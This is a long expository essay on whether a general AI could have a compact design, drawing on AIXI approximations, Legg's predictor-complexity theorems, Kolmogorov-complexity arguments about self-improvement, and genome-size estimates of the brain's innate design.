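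AIXItl takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps to make each decision. For $l = 100$, $2^l$ is about 1.3 × 10^30. If each program gets a million steps, a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 40 billion years for one decision, roughly three times the age of the universe. A hundred bits is only about twelve characters of text, so AIXItl would be choosing among extremely primitive agents. To include a program as long as the source code John Carmack predicts for AGI, about ten million bits, $2^l$ would need to have about three million digits.

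Levin search has the same exponential factor. Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, calls it general but computationally demanding and rarely applicable in practice. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, another approximation of Solomonoff's weighting, favours programs that are fast as well as short.

The factor $2^l$ arises because these methods learn nothing from programs that almost work. A programmer with such a program usually changes one line and tries again, while a blind search moves on to the next string of bits. A practical compact design would therefore need a short method for using partial success, and the theory of AIXI doesn't supply one.

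### Approximations that run

In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built an approximation that could run, called MC-AIXI-CTW. They replaced the sum over all programs with context tree weighting (CTW), a fast way of averaging over many models that predict the next digit from the last few. They also sampled possible futures at random ("MC" stands for Monte Carlo) instead of examining all of them. According to Franz, the games this one system learned without being programmed for any specific game included tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man, a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, several mazes, and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards.

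This was a modest step towards generality, but the agent could only find patterns within a fixed number of recent digits. A model that uses only the last hundred digits, for example, cannot detect that an event depends on something ten thousand digits earlier. Franz doubted that the approach could go much further, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length.

Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to do most of the computation during training. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained neural networks to predict each program's output symbol by symbol. Programs generated this way appear about as often as Solomonoff's weights prescribe, so a network that learned this data perfectly would match his method in the limit of unlimited data, program length and running time. In practice,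 they trained each network on 64 million sequences of 256 symbols.

Larger networks predicted better. The largest transformer (transformers are the architecture behind today's language models) matched context tree weighting on a simpler type of data, for which that method is the best possible predictor. Transformers trained on the random programs were also slightly more accurate at tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But transformers failed on Markov data and the algorithmic tasks when the sequences were 1,024 symbols long, four times the length they had trained on. Grau-Moya and colleagues don't claim that their networks are universal. A random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but a sample of 64 million programs won't include one that does.

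Still, this is the closest the theory has come to a compact design that works. The interpreter, the program generator and the training procedure are all short. The trained weights, like the table of the self-taught board-game program, take up much more space but add little complexity.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good predictions don't show that a network weights programs of length $l$ by $2^{-l}$, since it could be exploiting statistical regularities. That is true, but for AGI, how well a network predicts matters more than how closely it approximates Solomonoff induction.

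A more serious problem is that a network can be close to the ideal on average and still predict some sources badly. Li and Teng (*Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, preprint, October 2026) consider a network that falls short of the ideal by only $\eta$ bits on average. They prove that its extra prediction error, averaged over all sources by their weights, is at most about $0.69\,\eta$. On a single source $\mu$, however, the extra error can be of the order of $\eta \cdot 2^{K(\mu)}$. For example, suppose the ideal method gives an opening sequence a one-in-a-billion chance, and the network guesses blindly for a million digits whenever it sees that opening. This puts the network only a thousandth of a bit short of the ideal on average, but if a source always begins that way, the network makes a million blind guesses. Li and Teng developed and drafted all their proofs with AI tools, and say they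 have checked and revised them.

A network can therefore perform almost perfectly on average and still fail badly on a particular rare subject. Li and Teng propose reserving a share of the training data for rare but important subjects, and the guarantee then depends on that share. That should help, but someone has to decide which subjects are important.

### No free lunch

Critics of universal methods often cite the no-free-lunch theorems. Lattimore and Hutter state a version for classification, in which a learner sees the correct labels of some items and has to guess the rest. If the labels are 0 and 1 and every possible labelling is equally likely, any learner will be wrong half the time on the unseen items. This is because for each labelling that gives an unseen item a 1, there is another that gives it a 0 and is otherwise identical.

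Lattimore and Hutter reply that it's unreasonable to treat all problems as equally likely. If they were, a thousand years of blue skies would be no evidence about whether the sky will be blue or green tomorrow. Nearly all labellings, like nearly all strings of coin flips, are incompressible, so most of the problems being averaged contain nothing to learn. Solomonoff's weights are higher for structured problems, whatever their subject.

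They prove that under these weights some learner is wrong less than half the time, at least when the set of items is large enough and only a fixed number of labels are missing. The learner in their proof simply guesses 1 when every label it has seen is a 1. They call this result "extremely weak". They also describe a better algorithm that does well on all structured problems if it gets good training data, though it is computable only in the limit. They warn that unequal weights alone aren't enough, because under some unequal weightings every method still does equally well.

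The reply is right that the theorems don't rule out a general learner, because nobody needs one that can predict noise. But a problem only counts as structured if it has a short description, and whether a description is short depends on the reference computer.

### Bad reference computers

The choice of computer matters relatively little for Solomonoff's predictor, because changing it adds at most a constant to the complexity of any source, and so at most a constant to the number of mistakes. AIXI has no such bound. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that some reference computers make AIXI behave terribly, even though every program still has a positive weight.

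Leike and Hutter's main example is the "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they describe a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They construct a reference computer on which this world starts with a very large weight, about 99% in one case. AIXI then obeys the policy for as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from doing so, because under this prior any deviation has a 99% chance of ending all reward permanently. While it obeys, its observations fit the punishing world exactly as well as a normal one, so it never learns that deviating would go unpunished.

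In one example, AIXI earns a point for each digit it predicts correctly. The dogmatic AIXI sticks to a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than random guessing. A plain predictor could not get stuck like this, because it sees the next digit whatever it guesses, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes.

Another reference computer scrambles actions so that they appear to have no effect during the agent's lifetime, which makes every policy look equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl from acting at all. These results also undermine Legg and Hutter's intelligence score, since a policy of doing nothing gets almost the maximum on a suitable reference computer. Hutter had earlier proved that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some, but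 this doesn't set AIXI apart, because Leike and Hutter show that it is true of every policy.

The bad computers may not be very different from ordinary ones. In the example with the threshold of 0.01, the dogmatic computer can run any ordinary program with seven extra bits in front. To imitate the dogmatic computer, the ordinary one needs descriptions of itself, the policy and the threshold, which could also be short. So a rule that allows only computers with short translations in both directions might not exclude the bad ones. Leike and Hutter also point out that such a rule only moves the problem to choosing the computer that measures the translations. They describe an earlier, failed attempt to define a natural reference computer mathematically.

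A partial remedy is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward justifies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, whose average performance converges to the optimum on any reference computer. To do so, BayesExp must take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also satisfy this guarantee by walking into an inescapable trap, where all actions are equally bad and any of them therefore counts as optimal.

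### How much complexity comes back

Avoiding a bad reference computer probably adds little to the length of the design. Leike and Hutter built theirs to make AIXI fail, and an ordinary programming language has no built-in punishment for agents that disobey. A rule for exploration takes a few more lines. Nobody has proved that AIXI does well with an ordinary language, but there is no sign that making it do well would take millions of bits.

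Useful knowledge about the world could take millions of bits, but an ideal predictor doesn't need it in advance. Building in one bit of knowledge shortens the remaining description of the source by about one bit at most, so it lowers the limit on mistakes by about one. If the useful knowledge takes ten million bits, a predictor without it might make ten million extra mistakes, which is a small number for a system that reads many billions of digits. But an agent that can die from one mistake needs some knowledge before it acts, either in its code or from data that someone else has collected.

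For networks that only approximate the ideal, the choice of reference computer could do much more damage. Li and Teng's upper limit on the damage from switching computers includes the term $4^c\eta$, where $c$ is the largest difference between the two computers' measures of complexity. Andrei Kolmogorov guessed that reasonable computers differ by hundreds of bits. Even with $c = 100$, the factor $4^c$ is about 10^60, so the limit guarantees little, though the real damage may be far smaller.

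Limits on computing make most of the complexity necessary again. A budget of 10^27 steps, or about 32 years at 10^18 steps a second, lets a blind search find programs of at most 89 bits. Every bit of good guidance halves the work. Grau-Moya and colleagues sampled programs from a better distribution, which raised the yield of "interesting" ones by a factor of 137. That is worth about seven bits, and they proved that such changes can be made without losing universality. But for a program of ten million bits, 89 bits of search and seven bits of guidance hardly make a difference. Nearly all the rest has to come from programmers, from evolution, or from a method that gets far more out of its data than blind search does. The existence of AIXI is no evidence that such a method is short.

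## The proof that very general predictors must be complex

Solomonoff induction learns to predict every computable sequence, but no computer can run it. Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no short program that computers can run is nearly as general, even with unlimited time, storage and data. People often cite his theorem as proof that AGI must be complex. The proof is sound, but it depends on sequences that take so long to compute that no AGI will ever encounter them.

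### What counts as learning

Legg's predictors are programs that read any finite string of binary digits and output a guess at the next digit. He considers an infinite sequence $x_1x_2x_3\ldots$ that some program can generate, and feeds it to a predictor $p$ one digit at a time. The predictor "can learn to predict" the sequence if it makes only finitely many errors. In symbols, there must be a number $m$ such that

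$$p(x_1x_2\ldots x_n)=x_{n+1}\quad\text{for all } n\ge m.$$

$m$ can be enormous, and nobody has to know its value. A predictor that gets the first trillion digits wrong and all later ones right has learned the sequence.

By this lenient standard, any single computable sequence is easy to predict. If a program of 1,000 bits generates it, a predictor can count the digits seen so far, run that program until it has printed one more than that, and output the last digit. This predictor is only slightly longer than 1,000 bits and never makes an error, though it is useless for other sequences.

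### A sequence that does the opposite

For any predictor, Legg constructs a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step. He runs the predictor on the empty string and writes down the opposite of its guess. He then runs it on the digits written so far, writes down the opposite of the new guess, and repeats this step forever.

Take a toy predictor that guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie.

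| Digits so far | Guess | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The result is 10101..., which a child could continue, but the toy predictor gets every digit wrong. A programmer could add a rule to guess the opposite of the last digit as long as the digits have strictly alternated. The improved predictor learns 10101..., but the same construction now produces 11001010..., and the improved predictor gets every digit of this new sequence wrong.

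The program that writes such a contrary sequence consists of the predictor and a short wrapper that flips each guess and feeds it back. If the wrapper takes $c$ bits, the contrary sequence $\omega$ satisfies

$$K(\omega)\le K(p)+c,$$

where $K(p)$ is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as $p$. The wrapper is the same for every predictor, so $c$ is a constant.

Randomised predictors have the same problem. The wrapper can simulate one, estimate how likely it is to guess each digit, and write down the less likely digit, so the predictor does no better than coin flips. Legg credits the statistician A. P. Dawid with pointing out this more general impossibility earlier. Solomonoff induction avoids it only because no program can compute its predictions, so no program can generate the sequence that would defeat it.

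### How complex a general predictor must be

Suppose a predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of at most $n$ bits. It fails on its own contrary sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity of more than $n$ bits. But the contrary sequence is at most $c$ bits more complex than the predictor. Therefore

$$K(p)>n-c.$$

If the wrapper takes 200 bits, for example, a predictor that learns every sequence of up to ten million bits must have a complexity of more than 9,999,800 bits.

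The bound is almost exact, because Legg also describes a predictor of about $n$ bits that learns all these sequences. It runs every program of up to $n$ bits and uses one that matches the data to predict the next digit. Some programs eventually stop printing, and because of the halting problem the predictor can't compute which ones to wait for. Legg therefore builds in the number $h$ of these programs that print forever. After reading $k$ digits, the predictor runs all the programs in parallel until $h$ of them have printed $k+1$ digits. For large enough $k$, those are exactly the programs that never stop, and the predictor outputs the next digit of one that agrees with everything so far.

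Since $h$ is less than $2^{n+1}$, writing it down takes about $n+1+2\log_2(n+1)$ bits. For $n=1{,}000$, that is 1,021 bits, plus a fixed amount of code. Almost all of this predictor's complexity is therefore information about which programs run forever, and none of it is knowledge of chess, language or physics. A kludge with a separate module for every human skill would be long, but its length wouldn't give it this information.

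For any $n$, Legg also constructs a single sequence, with a complexity of only about $n$ bits, that no predictor shorter than $n$ bits can learn. He starts with a program that counts the errors of all the predictors below that length and copies the guess of whichever has made the fewest. The sequence differs from this program's guess at every step, so the predictor with the fewest errors is always wrong. Every short predictor therefore makes infinitely many errors, because one that stopped making them would eventually have the fewest and be wrong again.

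### The limit on proofs

Legg's other main theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about predictors. For any consistent system of axioms that can express the statement "this predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$", there is a threshold for $n$ above which the system can't prove the statement for any predictor, even though it is true of infinitely many.

The proof by contradiction assumes that the axioms can prove some predictor is this general. A program could then go through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and print the predictor. If the axioms prove nothing false, that predictor must have a complexity of more than $n-c$ bits. But the search program takes a fixed amount of code plus roughly $\log_2 n$ bits to specify $n$. If the code takes 1,000 bits and $n=5{,}000$, a program of about 1,020 bits would print a predictor with a complexity of nearly 5,000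 bits, which is impossible.

Legg puts the threshold for $n$ on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and reference computer. A thousand bits is about three lines of code, so the theorem applies to all but the simplest sources. He concludes that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. He extends both theorems to agents that learn from rewards, because these agents have to predict their rewards.

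But the theorem only rules out proofs that a predictor learns every sequence up to a given complexity. Mathematicians can still prove that a predictor learns a large and useful class of sequences, and Legg does so in the same paper.

Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, restated the two theorems after surveying learners that weigh hypotheses by their probability. The guarantees for these learners assume that the true hypothesis is on their list, which is a reason to make the list as long as possible. But a learner whose list covers every computable hypothesis can't be computable. They concluded that there is "no hope for a general learning algorithm" that is computable, implementable and able to learn any computable data. This is correct as worded, but they left out a result from the 2006 paper that makes it much less discouraging for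 AI.

### A short predictor for everything fast enough

The omitted result is that one short program learns every sequence that some program can generate quickly enough, printing the $n$th digit in fewer than $2^n$ steps for all sufficiently large $n$. After reading $n$ digits, this predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps. It keeps those that have reproduced all $n$ digits and printed at least one more. It then picks the first of these in a fixed order, starting with the shortest programs, and outputs that program's next digit.

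Once $n$ is large enough, the remaining candidates include a program that generates the sequence fast enough. Only finitely many programs come before it in the order, and the predictor permanently rules out any that prints a wrong digit, so it eventually stops making errors. The predictor's length doesn't depend on the complexity of the sequence, so about a page of code can learn sequences with a complexity of a million or a billion bits. Legg notes that replacing $2^n$ with a far more generous limit, such as $2^{2^n}$, would hardly lengthen the program.

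This doesn't contradict his theorem. The short predictor has a contrary sequence too, and a short program can generate it, but that program has to run the predictor to get each digit. After 50 digits, the predictor runs about $2^{51}$ programs for $2^{51}$ steps each, or about 5 × 10^30 steps in total. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 160,000 years to find the next digit. The contrary sequence therefore takes far too long to compute to be among those the predictor learns.

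Any sequence that defeats the short predictor must take at least $2^n$ steps to reach its $n$th digit, for infinitely many values of $n$. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* compares this with the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 elementary operations in its history. For $n$ above 400, $2^n$ exceeds this limit. Hibbard concludes that, in the physical world, Legg's short program is in effect an elegant universal predictor. Legg agrees that these sequences are "practically impossible to compute", so his lower bound on complexity has little bearing on AGI.

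But the short predictor isn't evidence for a practical compact design either. After 199 digits, a single guess would take more than 10^120 steps. The predictor could also make far more errors than Solomonoff's weighted vote, which makes at most 50 when a 50-bit program generates the sequence. More than 10^15 programs come before any 50-bit program in the predictor's order, and each may cause one error.

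Legg and colleagues describe a similar gap in their survey. If the true hypothesis has an initial weight of $2^{-20}$, a learner that averages over all hypotheses has a total error of at most 14 on their measure. The limit for a learner that follows only the most probable hypothesis is about 22 million, though they add that the actual error is often much smaller.

The lenient definition of learning hides these differences. Legg suggested restricting the resources of both the predictors and the programs that generate the sequences, and also considering how fast a predictor learns. He expected that analysis to be much harder.

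### When computing time counts

Legg remarks that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include computing time. The proof requires only that flipping a guess takes little computing. Generating a sequence that contradicts the predictor's every guess then takes little more computing than running the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence computable within some time limit must therefore sometimes exceed roughly that limit.

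This version applies to realistic sequences, but it doesn't require a long program. Levin complexity, which is length plus the logarithm of running time, can be high because a predictor is long or because it is slow. Legg's short predictor is slow. At $n=50$, its code is still a page long, but the logarithm of its running time is 102, compared with at most 50 for the sequences it is sure to learn. The theorem is therefore compatible with a compact design that uses a great deal of computing, because the required complexity can come from running time.

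*Logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class* gives a related limit for predictors that output probabilities. No such predictor can match every other predictor with the same running time, even up to a constant factor. The post leaves open whether a predictor with more time could match every predictor with less.

Contrary sequences can arise in practice when an opponent is trying to be unpredictable. Hibbard studied a game in which an "evader" sees each past guess and tries to make the next one wrong. He proved that a player on either side with enough computing power to simulate all possible opponents will win every round from some point on. He also ran experiments with simple players that used lookup tables, which grew when a player won and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one player eventually took all the computing resources, though frequent random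 moves could prevent this. Hibbard sees versions of this game in financial markets, warfare and politics. In such contests, a short program with more computing power could beat a longer one.

Some sequences are hard to predict even though a short, fast program generates them. A pseudorandom number generator stretches a short secret seed into a long stream of digits, and cryptographers believe that some generators produce output that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. Legg's short predictor would eventually learn the stream by trying every seed, so the obstacle is again computing time.

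Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, tested how well language models learn from equally short sources. They used cellular automata, which are rows of cells where a fixed rule sets each cell's next state based on its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits specify any of them. They trained the models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. The models quickly mastered rule 15, improved slowly on rule 54, and made no progress on rule 30. So the length of a source is a poor guide to how hard it is for a practical system to learn.

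### Predicting something more complex than oneself

Legg's theorem is about predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity. It does not mean, as some people think, that a predictor must be at least as complex as whatever it predicts. Legg gives the counterexample of a long random string followed by zeros forever. If the string is a million coin flips, the sequence has a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no errors once the flips are over.

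A simple predictor can also learn a sequence whose complex part never ends. Legg considers a random string that repeats forever. Every sufficiently long stretch contains the whole string, so the sequence never becomes simple. A short program that looks for a repeating block will still learn the sequence, whatever the block is. The predictor learns the million bits from the data, so they don't count toward $K(p)$, which measures only the starting program.

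The misreading would also imply that people lack general intelligence. If a person's guesses follow computable rules, that person has a contrary sequence too, and would get every digit of it wrong. An AGI needs to learn the tasks that people can learn, and those don't include predicting every short program's output.

When computing is limited, a predictor may even need to store more than the source contains. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules for cells on a grid produce recurring shapes that move and interact. A predictor with unlimited computing needs only the rules. One with limited computing does better if it also learns the shapes and how they behave. The game-playing system AlphaZero, a real version of the self-taught board-game program, likewise ends up with megabytes of weights.

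### Self-improvement

People also misuse Kolmogorov complexity to argue that recursive self-improvement is impossible. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes one such argument from Twitter. According to the argument, a program that predicts the world better must be more complex, but no program can output something more complex than itself, so no program can write a better successor.

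The claim about output is roughly true of a program that receives no data and has no source of randomness. The complexity of anything such a program prints can exceed the program's own by at most a constant number of bits. Even the millionth program in a chain of successors can add only a few dozen bits to that limit, because anyone can reproduce it by running the chain and stopping at number one million. *Complexity and Intelligence* gives the example of a simulated evolution with 10^44 organisms, which is one estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth. However intricate the winning organism looks, it is no more complex than the program that defines the simulation and the competition.

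The argument is mistaken because a better predictor need not be more complex. Adding random bits to a program makes it more complex without improving it. A commenter on the *Contra Anton* post compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other uses the formula for a parabola, and can be both simpler and more accurate. The argument would be stronger if the original program were already the shortest one that predicts as well as it does, but a program written by people is unlikely to be.

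A reply in *Does Kolmogorov complexity imply a bound on self improving* describes an extreme case in which a short program tests every possible program for intelligence and, after a huge amount of computing, outputs the best one found. If the test is short and measures general intelligence, the output would be an AGI with hardly more complexity than the program that found it. A successor that makes the same predictions a thousand times faster is also an improvement, though its Kolmogorov complexity is the same. Real AI systems can also take in outside data, so the limit on closed programs doesn't apply to them.

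Self-improvement has other limits. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* points out that if a model trains a successor only to reproduce its own outputs, perfect training produces an identical model. To improve, the system needs a test other than agreement with itself, such as an experiment or a proof checker. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, argues that a system can improve recursively by revising its own outputs, but not without bound.

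Training still needs outside information, but the share of the training data that comes from outside can shrink towards zero. In a simple model from the paper on lossy compressors, each round of training removes a fraction of what is left of the initial error, equal to the share of outside data in that round. If the share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, a thousandth of the initial error is left after 999 rounds.

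## The genome as an estimate of the innate design

Theory has shown that a short program can be generally intelligent if it has unlimited computing power, but it has not shown how long a program must be to work on a real machine. The human brain is generally intelligent with limited computing power, and it develops from a single fertilised cell. Some people therefore use the size of the human genome to estimate how long a starting program needs to be.

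They argue that the genome fixes whatever is innate in a human brain. It contains about three billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Each letter is one of four bases, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome takes about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Most cells have two copies of the genome, but the copies are nearly identical.) A brain with this innate design becomes generally intelligent after an ordinary upbringing, so they conclude that at least one starting program for general intelligence is no longer than 750 megabytes.

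A single example is enough to set an upper limit on the size of the innate design. But the genome's 750 megabytes is six times the storage Turing expected a finished machine to need, and 600 times the length of the program John Carmack predicts. The argument supports a compact design only if most of those bits are unnecessary.

### Reducing the figure

Most human DNA appears to do nothing useful. Comparisons between mammals suggest that natural selection preserves only about a tenth of the human genome, while mutations accumulate in the rest. The ENCODE project reported in 2012 that about 80% of the genome is biochemically active, but DNA can be active, for example by binding a protein, without serving any purpose. Because any letters can fill a useless stretch, a design needs to record only its length, which takes at most 32 bits. Keeping a tenth of the genome leaves about 600 million bits,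 or 75 megabytes. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because these comparisons can miss functional DNA that evolved recently.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil arrived at a much smaller number in 2010. According to a press report that the biologist P. Z. Myers quotes in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Kurzweil started with about 800 million bytes, compressed them losslessly to about 50 million, and assigned half of those to the brain. He equated the resulting 25 million bytes with a million lines of code. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that about a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain.

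Kurzweil relies on the genome's repetitiveness, citing a sequence called Alu that by his count occurs 300,000 times. But the copies have mutated, and lossless compression has to record every difference. Programs designed to compress DNA typically save only about a fifth of the space. Kurzweil's figure makes more sense as an estimate of what remains after discarding useless DNA, since half of 75 megabytes is 37.5. His estimates of the compressed genome have ranged from 30 million to 100 million bytes.

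Assigning half of the genome to the brain is the step with the least support. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, point out that most traits depend on many genetic variants and that most variants affect several traits. A gene that controls cell division, for example, helps to build the liver as well as the brain. A program that described only a brain could leave out the liver, but nobody knows how many bits this would save, so the safer limit is the whole 600 million bits.

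### The difference between humans and chimpanzees

In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen starts from the difference between human and chimpanzee DNA, which is about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. For the sake of argument, he assigns half of those bits to the brain. English text contains about one bit of information per letter, so 125 million bits are equivalent to about 25 million words, or some thirty copies of the King James Bible. Nielsen thinks a single person might never understand that much, but a group of specialists perhaps could.

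Unlike Kurzweil's figure, this one estimates the length of the instructions for turning the chimpanzee genome into the human one, written $K(\text{human} \mid \text{chimpanzee})$ in the notation of the chain rule. Those instructions are useful only to someone who already has the chimpanzee genome. Nielsen acknowledges that the key to intelligence may lie in what the two species share, but he guesses that the most interesting principles lie in how they differ. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, leans the other way. He sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamentally new principle that a mouse's brain lacks, so he thinks the step from mouse to human may be small. If he is right, Nielsen's 125 million bits leave out most of the design.

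Nielsen's count is also rough. It includes the differing letters but not their positions. Recording the positions would take about 750 million bits if the differences were scattered at random, but fewer in practice because some of them are in long blocks. However, most of the differences in the count are probably in DNA that does nothing.

| Estimate | Bits | Megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole genome, uncompressed | 6 billion | 750 |
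| The tenth that natural selection preserves | 600 million | 75 |
| Kurzweil's compressed genome | 400 million | 50 |
| Kurzweil's figure for the brain | 200 million | 25 |
| Nielsen's human–chimpanzee difference, brain only | 125 million | 16 |

All of these estimates are longer than Carmack's ten million bits, but they are a problem for the more extreme kludge views. If the brain had a million innate parts that shared no code, 600 million bits would allow only 600 bits for each part, or about two lines of code. A thousand parts could have nearly 2,000 lines each. The genome therefore has room for thousands of separate innate mechanisms, but hardly for millions unless they share most of their code.

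### Rules instead of a wiring list

The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Zador calculates that such a list would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain, a form of compression he calls the "genomic bottleneck". Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, contrast this with the worm *C. elegans*, whose genome can hold 200 million bits. A table of all possible connections between its 302 neurons would take about 90,000 bits, or a few times more if it included the strength of each connection.

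The human genome is only about thirty times as long as the worm's, and the marbled lungfish has more than forty times as much DNA as a human. Genome length is therefore a poor measure of how sophisticated an animal's brain is, and only sets a maximum on how much information the brain's innate design can contain.

Wiring rules can be very short. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size, though Zador admits that such a nervous system would probably not be very interesting. Another of his examples is to take the rules of Go and find the network that plays the game as well as possible. This rule is also short, but following it takes an enormous amount of computing.

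Zador uses the bottleneck to argue against the idea that animals start with little more than a clever learning method. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders can hunt from birth. Young deer mice raised by mothers of another deer mouse species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of newly hatched turtles heading for the sea. Zador concludes that evolution did most of the learning, over hundreds of millions of years and quadrillions of lives, and that an individual's learning builds on the result.

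His view is compatible with a limit of 600 million bits. The limit does not determine how much of the innate design is a general learning method and how much is specific information about burrows and predators. Someone who cites the small genome as evidence for a simple general learner needs a separate argument that the general method is a large or important part of the design.

### The dispute between Kurzweil and Myers

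Myers rejected Kurzweil's premise that the genome contains the brain's design. He argued that it contains molecular tools and bits of conditional logic that make cells respond to their surroundings, and that the brain emerges from the interactions of a few hundred billion cells. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote. He considered the program to be the organism's development.

Myers's example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which he said Kurzweil's compression would reduce to about 12 bytes. This is unfair to Kurzweil, because the savings come mainly from repetitive DNA, not from genes. Each amino acid takes three letters, so the gene's coding sequence is 552 letters, or 138 bytes. But Myers's main point was that RHEB's sequence does not reveal its function. Biologists had to discover by experiment that it helps control cell growth by interacting with other proteins.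 That is a good argument that the genome is hard to understand, but the design could still be short.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from its DNA. He only meant that the genome limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with its environment. He added that the brain is repetitive, with a module of four neuron types repeated about ten billion times in the cerebellum and a more complex module repeated about a billion times in the cortex.

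In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) answered that the size of a seed doesn't limit the complexity of the result, because later interactions keep adding information. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that operating systems and computer games must be simple. He also objected that neurons of the same type differ in important ways that the genome doesn't specify.

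The processor analogy is correct about learned content. Software reaches a computer from outside, as language reaches a child, and the size of the processor places no useful limit on either. But the analogy doesn't work for the starting program, because interactions that follow from the seed and the laws of physics add almost nothing to Kolmogorov complexity, however intricate the result. This is the rule $K(f(x)) \le K(x)+K(f)$ again, where $x$ is the genome and $f$ is the process that turns it into a brain. Myers's objection therefore matters if $f$ takes many bits to describe.

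### How many bits the decoder could add

Suppose $g$ is the functional part of the genome and $d$ is a description of everything else that development needs, including physics, the egg cell and the womb. Write $r$ for random events during development and $e$ for the person's experiences. If the process that produces the brain $b$ is computable, then

$$K(b \mid r,e) \le K(g)+K(d)+c,$$

where $c$ is a small constant. The random events don't count towards the design, because a computer can flip coins of its own. Mitchell and Cheney note that even genetically identical animals raised in nearly identical conditions differ, and that development reliably copes with this noise. The random differences between neurons can therefore make one particular brain very complex without lengthening the recipe for a working brain.

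Physics probably adds very little to $d$. The basic equations fit on a few pages, and a few dozen constants measured to ten digits come to about a thousand bits. One critic of Kurzweil suggested that the constants could encode part of the brain's design, because people can only observe a universe that produces people. But the same constants also have to produce cats and worms. Any further design information would also have to be in digits that physicists have not measured, and it is hard to see how such tiny differences could guide development through the random jostling of molecules in a cell.

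The egg cell is more of a concern. Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to the compressed code inside a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data, such as pictures of horses, through a narrow layer and to generate new examples from the result. In their analogy, evolution does the compressing and development is the decoder. This seems at first to strengthen Myers's objection, because the decoder in such a network usually contains far more information than the code. A few hundred numbers might be enough to generate a picture of a horse, but only with a decoder that has millions of learned weights.

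But an embryo builds its decoder as it grows, mostly by following the same genome. Mitchell and Cheney point out that the proteins already in the egg, and the chemical packaging of its DNA, depend on the genomes of the previous generation. Therefore, $g$ already contains much of the information needed to describe the egg.

Even a separate description of the egg could be fairly short. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024). The genome already contains the protein sequences, so the description only needs the amount and location of each protein. At a generous 1,000 bits per protein, that is 20 million bits. An hourly record of a hundred quantities in the womb, such as temperature and hormone levels, would take about 6.5 million bits over nine months at ten bits each. These figures are guesses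 and omit some structures, such as membranes, but together they add less than 5% to the 600 million bits from the genome. The two descriptions would have to be more than twenty times longer to double the total.

*The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* argues that genomic "encoding" is a metaphor and that factors outside the genome can change development without changing the DNA. This is true, but a factor can have a large effect while carrying little information. For example, the temperature of a turtle's nest can determine a hatchling's sex, but this provides only one bit of information.

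Computing time is a much more serious problem. Chemistry does an enormous amount of computation during development, and a program that simulated every molecule could be short but would take far too long to run. Shortcuts can take far more bits. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has about 90 million weights. At 32 bits each, they take up nearly three billion bits, five times as much as the functional genome, and protein folding is only one step in development. Most of those bits are learned content, but the example shows that a program fast enough to be useful could be longer than the genome.

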